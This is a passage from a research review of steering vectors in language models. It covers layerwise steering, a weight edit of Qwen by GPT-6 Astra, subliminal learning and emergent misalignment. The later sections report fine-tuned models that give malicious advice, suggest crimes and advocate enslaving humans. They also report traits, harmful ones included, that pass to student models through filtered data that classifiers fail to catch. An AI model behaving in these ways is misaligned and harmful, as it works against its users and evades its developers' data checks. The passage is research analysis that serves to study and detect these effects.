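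One direction does very well on the sufficiency test, but many different layers pass it, perhaps not all for the same reason.

### Following the shift through the network

A vector added at layer 5 might travel through the network and arrive at layer 15 as roughly the vector that training would have found there. All the single-layer vectors would then be one direction, seen at different depths. To test this idea, Sinii and colleagues added the vector sᵢ at layer i and recorded the shift at each later layer ℓ:

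Δ(x) = h_ℓ(x, with sᵢ) − h_ℓ(x)

They then calculated two averages over many tokens x:

consistency = average of cos(Δ(x), mean shift)

alignment = average of cos(Δ(x), s_ℓ)

Consistency shows whether the push still points the same way for different texts. Alignment shows whether it points along the vector trained at layer ℓ. For the vector added at layer 0 of Qwen, the results were:

| Layer where the shift is measured | 1 | 5 | 14 | 20 | 25 | 27 |
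|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Alignment with that layer's vector | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Consistency in Qwen was at least 0.8 one layer after any injection, then fell gradually and recovered near the output. Sinii and colleagues report that it always stayed above 0.3, though their raw figures include a few values of 0.29. Consistency fell sooner in Llama, to as low as 0.74 after one layer and 0.24 in the middle of the network, before rising again.

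These values are far above chance, but the shifts still vary a lot. By layer 25, where the cosine is 0.31, only about 10% of the squared length of a typical shift lies along the common direction, so the effect of the added vector now depends on the text.

Alignment fell much faster. The shift from layer 15 was partly aligned with the vector trained at layer 16, with a cosine of 0.55, but the cosine fell to 0.15 by layer 20. Between layers further apart, many values were close to the 0.017 typical of random vectors in 3,584 dimensions.

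Gangloff found that directions turn with depth, so this is a better test of a single direction than comparing s₅ and s₁₅ directly. The network carries s₅ forward to layer 15, which keeps the comparison within one layer, but the simple account still fails.

At the output, however, the shifts became similar again. Sinii and colleagues averaged the final shift for each injection layer in Qwen and compared the averages. Those for layers 0 to 26 had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another and formed two loose groups, layers 0 to 17 and layers 18 to 26. The average for the last layer had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

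Very different added vectors can easily produce shifts in similar directions after the next layer. Suppose that layer adds 5(x + y) to the third number of an activation (x, y, z). Adding (1, 0, 0) before the layer shifts its output by (1, 0, 5), and adding (0, 1, 0) shifts it by (0, 1, 5). The added vectors are at right angles, but the resulting shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. Since the vectors have similar effects on the output, another possible explanation is that they differ mainly in entries that later layers ignore, as the refusal vectors with a shared circuit did. To check whether direction matters, the researchers trained further vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, each at right angles to those before it. Each did worse than the last, so the original direction could not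 be replaced by just any other, though moderately different directions might still work as well. Training the same layer several times from different random seeds would help test this. If two such vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.3, low alignment between layers would be much less surprising.

Either way, these interventions reach the same end point in different ways, and one fixed vector can't describe what they do at every layer.

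### The last two layers

A vector added at the last layer has no later layers to act through, so it can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. In Qwen, the token that best matched the vector under the logit lens was "To", with a cosine of 0.37. Over 1,000 problems, "To" also gained the most probability, almost entirely as the first token of the solution.

Sinii and colleagues then left out the vector and instead began the untrained model's answer with "To". Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the last-layer vector. An opening such as "To solve this" probably leads the model to write a worked solution, when it might otherwise have begun less usefully. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. With greedy decoding, however, writing "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector is still applied after the first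 token, when it no longer helps.

The vector added at the second-to-last layer can still act through the last layer, and in Qwen it scored 36.9%, higher than the last-layer vector. To find where the extra gain came from, Sinii and colleagues inserted the vector at three points in the last layer: before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after both. Inserting it after both did about as well as the last-layer vector. Inserting it between them kept over half of the full gain, so much of the effect comes through the MLP.

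One attention head accounted for the rest. Applying the vector only to that head's values closed the gap, while applying it to any single head's queries or keys did little. The attention pattern hardly mattered, for the same reason as with Cheng's refusal vectors. A vector trained directly between attention and the MLP scored 38.8%, so skipping attention did not lower the score.

Besides changing the opening, this vector made the model more likely to produce words for the process ("calculations" instead of "solution"), line breaks and the marks that begin Python comments. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the process words may stop the model from finishing too early. In Llama, inserting the vector after attention kept about 70% of its gain, but no single attention head explained the rest.

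Vectors in the middle layers are the most effective and the least understood. Sinii and colleagues say these vectors are harder to trace to one component, so the explanation based on "To" covers a little over half of Qwen's total gain and about a fifth of Llama's.

### Borrowed vectors

If a vector amplifies something a model can already do, it may also work in a close relative of that model. Sinii and colleagues moved complete sets of vectors, one per layer, between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model, and calculated

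relative gain = (score with borrowed vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none)

Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised the general base model's score from 12.0% to 30.0%, while the model's own vectors raised it to 36.4%. The transferred vectors therefore produced 0.74 of the gain from the model's own vectors. This relative gain was only 0.32 when the general base model's vectors were added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The worst result was −0.34, for the mathematical vectors in the instruction-tuned 7B model. This was a loss of one percentage point, because that model gained only three points from its own vectors.

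Transfer in Llama depended on the prompt format. With the format used for the base model, the base model's vectors raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 3.3% to 17.0%. With a different format, the instruction-tuned model scored 11.8% without the vectors and 11.7% with them. The vectors had probably mostly helped the model handle an unfamiliar format.

### When a weight update equals an activation shift

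Why should an added vector be able to replace training at all? Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare what small changes of each kind do to an MLP. The MLP first computes a list of hidden numbers m from the activation h, then multiplies it by an output matrix W_d. To a first approximation, changing its weights changes its output by

(ΔW_d) m + W_d Δm

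Adding a small vector Δh to the activation before the MLP gives only a term of the second kind. In that term, fine-tuning contributes (ΔW)h and steering contributes W(Δh), where W stands for the matrices that produce m. Steering can therefore imitate fine-tuning in that term if WΔh = (ΔW)h. This condition usually has more equations than Δh has entries, so the match is usually approximate.

The first term, (ΔW_d)m, requires steering after the MLP. Adila and colleagues go one step further and steer after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream, where they can also make up for changes in attention. At that point there is a perfect answer in principle:

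δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

This is the shift, and adding it would reproduce the fine-tuned model's activation exactly. But it differs from text to text, so the practical question is how simple a rule can be and still approximate it. Adila and colleagues trained rules in which δh depends on h. These rules had 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the full model, and their accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average.

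The theory therefore explains why changes to activations can replace changes to weights, but not why Sinii's much simpler method, which adds the same vector for every text, works so well. A constant vector is enough only when the useful part of the shift is nearly the same across texts.

Adila and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning and steering can't always express the same function. Suppose a layer turns a number x into x + F(x), where F(x) = max(0, x), so that 2 becomes 4 and −2 stays −2. Fine-tuning can triple F(x), so the layer gives 8 and −2. Steering that multiplies the layer's output acts on the whole sum, so doubling it gives 8 and −4. This kind of steering can't change F(x) without changing x too. Training both together, with a constraint that keeps them from learning the same thing, did up to 3.8% better than either alone.

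Equal accuracy on one task also doesn't guarantee equal behaviour elsewhere. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* builds a direction from weights instead of activations. It subtracts the weight changes of a small fine-tune that induces the opposite of a behaviour from those of one that induces the behaviour. Adding this direction to a model's weights altered traits such as sycophancy, and the changes often generalised further than those from activation steering.

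### The Astra edit

In November 2026, a public dispute began over how weights relate to steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, without any gradient-based training. The small model is well known for tending to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens when it reasons before answering. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues described this as a language model "natively" reading and writing weights, and predicted that such models would soon optimise neural networks by reasoning about them.

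The next day, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the announcement conflated different experiments. Astra identified the purpose of some tiny networks from their raw weights without tools, but for Qwen it wrote Python programs.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed what those programs did from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. From these it computed a difference-in-means direction u for looping. It then edited the output matrices of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. Each column w_j of such a matrix is a vector that the MLP adds in proportion to one of its hidden numbers, h_j. The edit was

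w_j → w_j − α (u·w_j) u

With α = 1, this removes the column's component along u. With α = 6, it reverses and amplifies that component. For example, if u = (1, 0), the column (2, 3) becomes (0, 3) with α = 1 and (−10, 3) with α = 6.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on training problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |
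| Random direction | 12.5% |

Removing the direction at just two layers repaired much of the fault, and removing a random direction hardly helped. By the standards of the earlier cases, this is good evidence that the direction matters.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, pointed out that the edit is a form of activation steering. Write v_j for −α(u·w_j), or zero if Astra left the column alone. The edited matrix then outputs

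W′h = Wh + (v·h) u

This is the rank-one correction from the first section with u in place of b, so the size of the shift along u depends linearly on the current activations.

Every rank-one weight edit of this kind can be described as steering, so the formula alone can't show whether the edit was "native". Astra's method is better evidence, because it followed the standard steering recipe: contrasting texts, taking a difference of averages, choosing layers and searching over strengths. According to Barry, finding u took 15 minutes, while choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours of trial and error.

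Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which all the conditions are linear, to find the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by a set amount and barely affects productive tokens. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. Wang and colleagues also improved on Astra's edit, by training the vector that determines how hard to push. They describe Astra as a clever researcher using known methods, which fits this experiment better than Takehi's description.

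Astra chose to use short synthetic texts, which Wang and colleagues found gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real solutions. The difference was small in Barry's tests, perhaps because the linear program chose a new v to suit the direction from real solutions, which scored 47.8%.

### A second direction for the same fault

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, was the first to compare Astra's edit with ordinary training of equally few weights. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using correct solutions that the small model had written with its reasoning mode off. Changing 140 weights raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

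Most of the selected weights multiply four hidden numbers that hardly vary from token to token. If such a number is always about 2, adding (0.1, 0) to the column of weights it multiplies adds about (0.2, 0) to every activation. The model's layers have no built-in constants, so training added one through these weights. Syed checked this with an edit restricted to the four columns these numbers multiply. The original model scored 11.5% on 96 problems, and the edit raised this to 42.7%. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model instead, one in each of the first three layers, gave 45.8%.

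The unedited model scores 41.0% with its reasoning mode off, so the small edits mostly restore an ability that looping had hidden. A small edit is also not necessarily precise. Training 1,398 weights at random positions achieved almost nothing, but training 139,750 random ones, about as many as Astra changed, reached 43.4%.

Syed's direction and Astra's are almost unrelated. Syed's 1,398-weight edit writes four vectors, and at most 1% of the squared length of any of them lies along u. Syed's edit applies a constant push and makes the model finish early, whereas Astra's pushes harder on looping text and lets the model reason for a long time. At 4,096 tokens, the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%, but at 32,768 tokens they scored 45.7% and 52.1%. Adding a larger version of Syed's edit to Astra's, at half strength, gave 62.2% with about half as many tokens as Astra's edit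 alone.

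## Traits passed on through number sequences

The edits to Qwen's weights resembled steering, but they were built or trained to fix a known fault. Ordinary fine-tuning can also install something close to a steering vector unintentionally. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy came to prefer owls, although its training data contained only numbers.

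Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the copy that learns from it is the student. Training a student on a teacher's output is called distillation, and developers often filter the output first to remove unwanted content. Cloud and colleagues discarded every answer that broke a strict number format, but the student still picked up the trait. Neither manual inspection nor language model classifiers could reliably detect the trait in the remaining data. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a harmful tendency instead of a love of owls.

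The trait transfer mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen 2.5 student. The sequences therefore contain patterns specific to the model that wrote them, rather than numbers that any model would associate with owls.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that a single steering vector accounts for most of the effect. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations by much the same vector on every input. This makes the word "owl" more likely, but it also slightly changes everything else the teacher writes, including its choice between equally good numbers. Filtering out mentions of owls doesn't undo the changes to the numbers.

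Suppose the owl vector is (2, 0, 2), and that adding 1 to the first number of an activation raises the logit of "7" by 0.1 relative to that of "3". When the original model is equally likely to choose either, the teacher chooses 7 about 55% of the time. A student can imitate this by increasing the first number of its own activations, which moves them along (1, 0, 0). This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the owl vector, so learning to write more sevens also moves the student towards owls. In another model the owl vector might be (0, 2, 0), and the same change would not move the student towards owls.

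### The teacher vector and the student vector

Blank and colleagues tested this in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They gave each teacher a system prompt such as "You love cats" and trained each student on 10,000 filtered number sequences with rank-eight LoRA. They then defined two vectors at each layer:

v_teacher = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

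Here x is a request for numbers, h is the original model's activation and h_student is the student's. The teacher vector is the average shift caused by the system prompt, and the student vector is the average shift caused by training. To follow the student as it learned, they computed

similarity after n steps = average over all layers of cos(v_teacher, student's average shift after n steps)

For every trait, the similarity rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but it stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. Teacher vectors for different traits also have a lot in common, so Blank and colleagues repeated the comparison after subtracting the average over traits, much as Gangloff centred the mathematical vectors. Each student vector was still very similar to its own teacher's vector, but its similarity to other teachers' vectors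 was typically near zero.

### Tests at both ends

Across six training runs, Qwen students named the cat as their favourite animal in an average of 67.7% of answers, compared with 2.0% for the original model. To test whether the student vector alone could produce this preference, Blank and colleagues added it to the original model. The model then named the animal much more often, though Qwen still named it less often than its student did.

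To see whether the vector was necessary, they replaced the student's component along it with the original model's component, instead of removing it altogether:

h′ = h_student − (h_student·u) u + (h·u) u

where u is the student vector scaled to length one. If u is (0.71, 0, 0.71), and training has changed an activation from (2, 5, 4) to (4, 6, 6), this gives (2, 6, 4). It undoes what training did along u and keeps the rest, whereas removal would give (−1, 6, 1), which may be unlike anything the model normally computes. The replacement eliminated over half of the trait. Some of it remained, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything.

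They also kept the system prompt but removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Students did acquire the trait when trained on numbers from the original model, steered with the teacher vector and given no trait prompt.

The vector may not account for most of the prompt's effect on the numbers. Adding it to the original model at half strength, at one token position, made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, but closed only 32% of the gap between having no prompt and having the cat prompt. Adding it at higher strength might close more of the gap.

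The vector's label may also be too specific. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. Students of a teacher told to hate cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher told to love cats and 8% for the original model. These students seem to have learned the concept of cats rather than the teacher's attitude towards them. The teacher's attitude did matter for owls and the colour crimson, which students of hostile teachers rarely named as their favourites.

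### Which traits transfer, and to which models

If the student learns a vector, the trait should transfer only when that vector can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals in Qwen. For each animal, they steered the original model with the teacher vector and separately trained a student. The rates at which the steered model and the student preferred the animal had a rank correlation of 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs produced no preference when added to the model, and none of these preferences transferred. The peacock vector steered well, but the preference didn't transfer after the usual two passes through the data. It did after ten.

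The correlation could partly reflect how readily Qwen names each animal, since a familiar animal may do well in both tests. The amount of data also matters. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal grew more than its preference for any alternative. It did for two of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, and for 14 with 40,000. With little data, a teacher that loved tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. Some preferences that seem not to transfer may just need more examples.

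Students can also learn a vector that has no recognisable effect. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, and the students' activations still shifted in those directions. They call the general process steering vector distillation, and subliminal learning is the special case where the vector has a meaning but the data don't.

This also explains why transfer between models is weak. Cat numbers from Qwen 2.5 7B changed the cat rate of Qwen students of other sizes by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer, failed in both directions. Steering a model with its own vector made its trait-influenced text easier to predict, but steering OLMo with its vector made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. However, Dong and colleagues found some transfer between model families after subtracting the effect of matched data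 without the trait.

### The role of the optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Blank and colleagues found that gradients on the teacher's numbers had a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. Whether the student learned from it depended on the optimiser. Adam transmitted the trait, but plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not, even when both reached a similar loss. In outline, for a weight w with gradient g,

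SGD: change in w ∝ −g

Adam: change in w ∝ −average(g) / √average(g²)

Suppose one weight's gradient alternates between +100 and −100, while another's is always 0.01. With SGD, the first weight moves 10,000 times as far as the second at every step, so a learning rate low enough to keep the first stable barely changes the second. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, so the second weight makes steady progress, while the alternating gradients of the first mostly cancel.

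Something similar seems to happen in LoRA. When Blank and colleagues froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and trained the rest with one fixed learning rate, the student still acquired the trait. SGD's difficulty therefore came from a few weights with unusually large gradients.

Other researchers have transmitted traits with SGD. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it worked about as well as AdamW, a common version of Adam, in the same Qwen model. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with Nief's settings. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also succeeded with SGD after an extensive search for good settings, though they gave their teachers a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. An adaptive optimiser evidently makes transfer easier, but the claim that it is necessary is too strong.

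### Low-rank training or too little data?

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only under low-rank training. When they trained every weight of Qwen, Llama or OLMo (full fine-tuning), the students showed no more of the trait than the original models. Students of steered teachers did learn the steering vector under full fine-tuning, but less well and less consistently than under low-rank training. Nief and colleagues found that too high a rank also prevented transfer. In their cat experiment, students named the cat in 39.0% of answers at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256.

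The restriction now appears to result from the training settings. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Low ranks then transmitted the trait with 10,000 examples. Every rank transmitted it with 250,000, and full fine-tuning came close to LoRA as the number of examples approached a million. Morgulis and Hewitt also transmitted traits with full fine-tuning, as did Amjith and colleagues.

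Low-rank training still needs much less data. This fits Blank's account, because a rank-one correction is already close to a steering vector. Repeating old examples works less well than adding new ones. At high ranks, 10,000 examples repeated 40 times were less effective than 25,800 examples used twice.

Feng also found a flaw in the number sequences that Blank and colleagues released. They used the same random seed for all of their roughly 30,000 requests, so the first number of each answer varied much less than it should have. This reduced the amount of independent data and may have made full fine-tuning look worse than it is.

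### Recovering the vector as an inverse problem

A student might need so many examples because a small set contains too little information about the vector, or because that information is noisy. Chen, Ding and colleagues (October 2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with a known vector t, froze the weights, and trained a new vector s on the resulting numbers. The cosine similarity between s and t directly measures how much of t the student has recovered.

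They trained s in two ways. With hard labels, as in normal fine-tuning, the student learns only from the token the teacher wrote. With soft labels, it learns from the probability the teacher gave to every token. If the teacher gives 7 a probability of 55%, a soft label includes that exact figure, while estimating it from hard labels takes many examples because each label records only one token.

A few hundred sequences were enough to recover t almost perfectly with soft labels, but recovery was much poorer with hard labels, even after tens of thousands of sequences. A small set therefore contains enough information to recover t, and noise is the main problem. Yet at the start of training, the two kinds of label gave nearly the same gradient, and both were poorly aligned with t.

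Chen and colleagues explain this with a matrix F, the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small push in each direction changes the predicted numbers. For small vectors, the first training step points along

F t − noise

so it exaggerates the parts of t that affect the numbers strongly and understates the rest. Since F has no negative eigenvalues, F t never points away from t. This agrees with a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, that one sufficiently small training step on any output moves the student towards a teacher with the same starting weights.

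Later steps correct the distortion. Let λᵢ be the effect on the numbers of a push in direction i, tᵢ the part of t in that direction, ξᵢ the noise and η the learning rate. After k steps the student has learned

sᵢ = [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^k] (tᵢ − ξᵢ/λᵢ)

The term in square brackets grows from zero towards one, and does so slowly if λᵢ is small. Dividing by λᵢ undoes the distortion of t but magnifies the noise. With N training tokens, the final error in direction i is typically about 1/√(Nλᵢ).

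For example, let t = (1, 1), with λ = 1 for the first number and 0.1 for the second. The first step points along (1, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with t. With η = 0.5, the student has learned 97% of the first number after five steps but only 23% of the second. It takes 50 steps to learn 92% of the second. If N is 100, the typical final error is 0.1 in the first number and 0.32 in the second.

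The best time to stop training therefore comes later with more data. With 500 sequences and hard labels, Chen's student was closest to the teacher's vector after 100 steps and then moved away from it. With 8,000 sequences, it was closest after 880 steps. Fresh answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts, as one would expect if more data helps by averaging out noise.

Chen and colleagues point out that their set-up is much simpler than ordinary subliminal learning. Teacher and student each use one small vector, shared by nearly all layers, with no system prompt or LoRA. Whether noise also explains why full fine-tuning needs up to a million examples remains to be tested.

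### An average over layers

Blank's similarity score is an average over all layers, but it is weak evidence of a change throughout the network. A cosine of 0.5 at every layer gives the same average as 0.9 at half the layers and 0.1 at the rest. The score also compares the student with a separate teacher vector at each layer, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that one vector describes the whole network. A change in a few early layers could also raise the cosine at many later ones.

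The interventions don't settle the matter either. The main text describes those on the student as taking place at a single layer, but the settings in the appendix are more varied. For Qwen they were:

| Test | Layer the vector came from | Where they applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the student vector | 10 | All layers |
| Replacing the student's component | 10 | All layers |
| Adding the teacher vector | 23 | Layer 23 |
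| Removing the teacher vector | 20 | All layers |

Using the layer 10 vector at every layer assumes that the direction hardly drifts between layers. If it drifts, part of what training changed at layer 25 lies outside the layer 10 direction, and the replacement doesn't affect that part. This could be one reason some of the trait remained. As with refusal, success at all layers together doesn't show that every layer matters. In Gemma, Blank and colleagues replaced the component only at layer 18. This tests whether the trait depends on the direction at that layer, not whether training changed the other layers in the same way.

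Nief and colleagues recovered most of the trait by switching on the LoRA corrections only in the MLPs of the first half of the layers, and only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud"). Switching on all the other corrections instead produced little of it. Shifts in the later layers may therefore result largely from changes in the earlier ones.

Unlike a plain steering vector, the student's change also varies with context. Nief's cat students named the cat in 39.0% of answers with the default system prompt, but in only 2.6% with an empty one. A rank-one correction can produce this variation because it can add much more of its vector at "Qwen" than elsewhere. At ranks below 64, keeping only the strongest rank-one part of each correction preserved most of the effect.

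Morgulis and Hewitt steered their teachers over different ranges of layers and compared each student's shift with the steering vector, layer by layer. The two were most similar around the layers where the teacher had been steered, and steering deeper layers moved the peak deeper. An average over layers would hide this pattern. The numbers evidently carry information about which layers were steered, as well as the direction of steering.

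Amjith and colleagues come closest to measuring the share of the shift. Their student vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shift caused by the teacher's prompt, so about 40% of a student vector's squared length lay along the teacher's direction. Much of this overlap was common to all traits, and subtracting the average over related traits reduced the cosine to 0.31, or about 10% of the squared length. On images unrelated to the trait, the average change in activations accounted for 44% of the squared length of the individual changes, compared with 32% to 39% for students whose teachers had no trait. More than half of the change therefore varied from image to image, and adding a single vector could not reproduce that part.

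## Narrow training that makes a model broadly harmful

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. A model can also learn something much broader than its data when the data are plainly bad but cover only one subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and advocated enslaving humans. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against human values. Such a broad effect would make sense if training had simply pushed the model's activations along an existing direction for harmful behaviour.

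In the usual test, researchers ask the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes how another language model then scores each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Betley and colleagues later stressed that an affected model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, which distinguishes the effect from a jailbreak.

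In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance has the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning also produced this effect, although a reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

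### One vector from misaligned answers

Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a rank-one LoRA correction to a single weight matrix was enough to produce it. Some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained 99% coherent. A rank-one correction can only add multiples of one vector to the matrix's output, so the change there lies along one direction by construction. It is not yet clear whether models trained on other data arrive at the same direction.

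Soligo and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, took a misaligned model of this kind and computed

v = mean(activations on its misaligned answers) − mean(activations on its aligned answers)

Both averages come from the same fine-tuned model, so anything that training added equally to all its answers cancels. Adding v to the original model made it misaligned. Removing the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned, so the direction was not specific to the model it came from.

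The direction therefore passes the sufficiency test and at least partly passes the necessity test. But Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment, and different rank-one corrections within one model seemed to specialise in different kinds. So training can change more than the shared direction, even when that direction controls the behaviour.

An honesty direction also kept working after such training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty vector from the original model raised honesty above its original level and partly reversed the other effects. The paper concludes that the training does not rotate the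 honesty direction, but the experiment can't establish this because the old vector could still work if the direction had rotated. Even after a 45-degree rotation, the old and new directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Computing the honesty vector again in the fine-tuned model and comparing it with the original would show whether the direction had rotated.

### A sudden turn during training

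Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition during training. According to Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, the directions of the LoRA correction rotate around the time the misalignment emerges. What moves is therefore a vector in the weights. To detect a turn, one takes that vector v at three moments in training and computes

turn at step t = cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t)

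Suppose the vector goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (3, 0). The differences from the middle point are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and their cosine is −1, so the path is straight. If the vector's last step is to (2, 1) instead, the path turns at a right angle and the cosine is 0. If it goes back to (1, 0), the cosine is +1.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B and risky financial advice, alternating phases of bad and good advice to see whether the turn would recur. The measure spiked at about step 200 of the first phase. It didn't spike in later phases, but moved up and down with no clear relation to behaviour. The paper concludes that the turn doesn't reliably mark the onset of misalignment. Its evidence on the first spike is weaker than it could be, because the spike comes from a run with one rank-one correction, while the misalignment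 scores it is compared with come from a run with rank-32 corrections throughout the model.

A turn in the weights and a change in behaviour need not happen at the same time. The effect of a correction depends on its size as well as its direction, so the vector could turn early and only later grow long enough to change the model's answers.

Rao and colleagues also found a flaw in their evidence for quick recovery. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and more bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the lengths were similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly fast recovery in GPT-4o, with 35 small training steps on secure code reducing misalignment to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model remained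 more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on code. The habit of writing insecure code is therefore at least partly separable from the broad misalignment.

### Persona features

Soligo's method needs examples of misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues instead let a sparse autoencoder propose directions. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, where it learned 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. For each feature i they computed

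Δᵢ = average activation of feature i after fine-tuning − its average before

They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered GPT-4o with each, allowing at most 10% of the answers to become incoherent. Adding any of the ten features with the strongest effect made the original model more misaligned, and subtracting them made misaligned models less so.

The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Its increase after fine-tuning distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

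Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining on internet text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning data more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Some models that reinforcement learning had made misaligned referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation, since vectors for traits such as evil, extracted early in pretraining, could still steer the finished OLMo 3 7B.

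No single persona describes the whole change. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. Adding a satire feature also produced factual errors. Models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways, and no model's misbehavior matched the pattern of any one feature.

Misaligned behaviour also doesn't increase in proportion to a feature's activity. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. A shift along this direction can therefore serve as an early warning before the usual test detects a problem, but it doesn't mean that the model already behaves badly.

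### Four open models and random features

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject, to exclude changes that any training on that subject would cause. Training on bad advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

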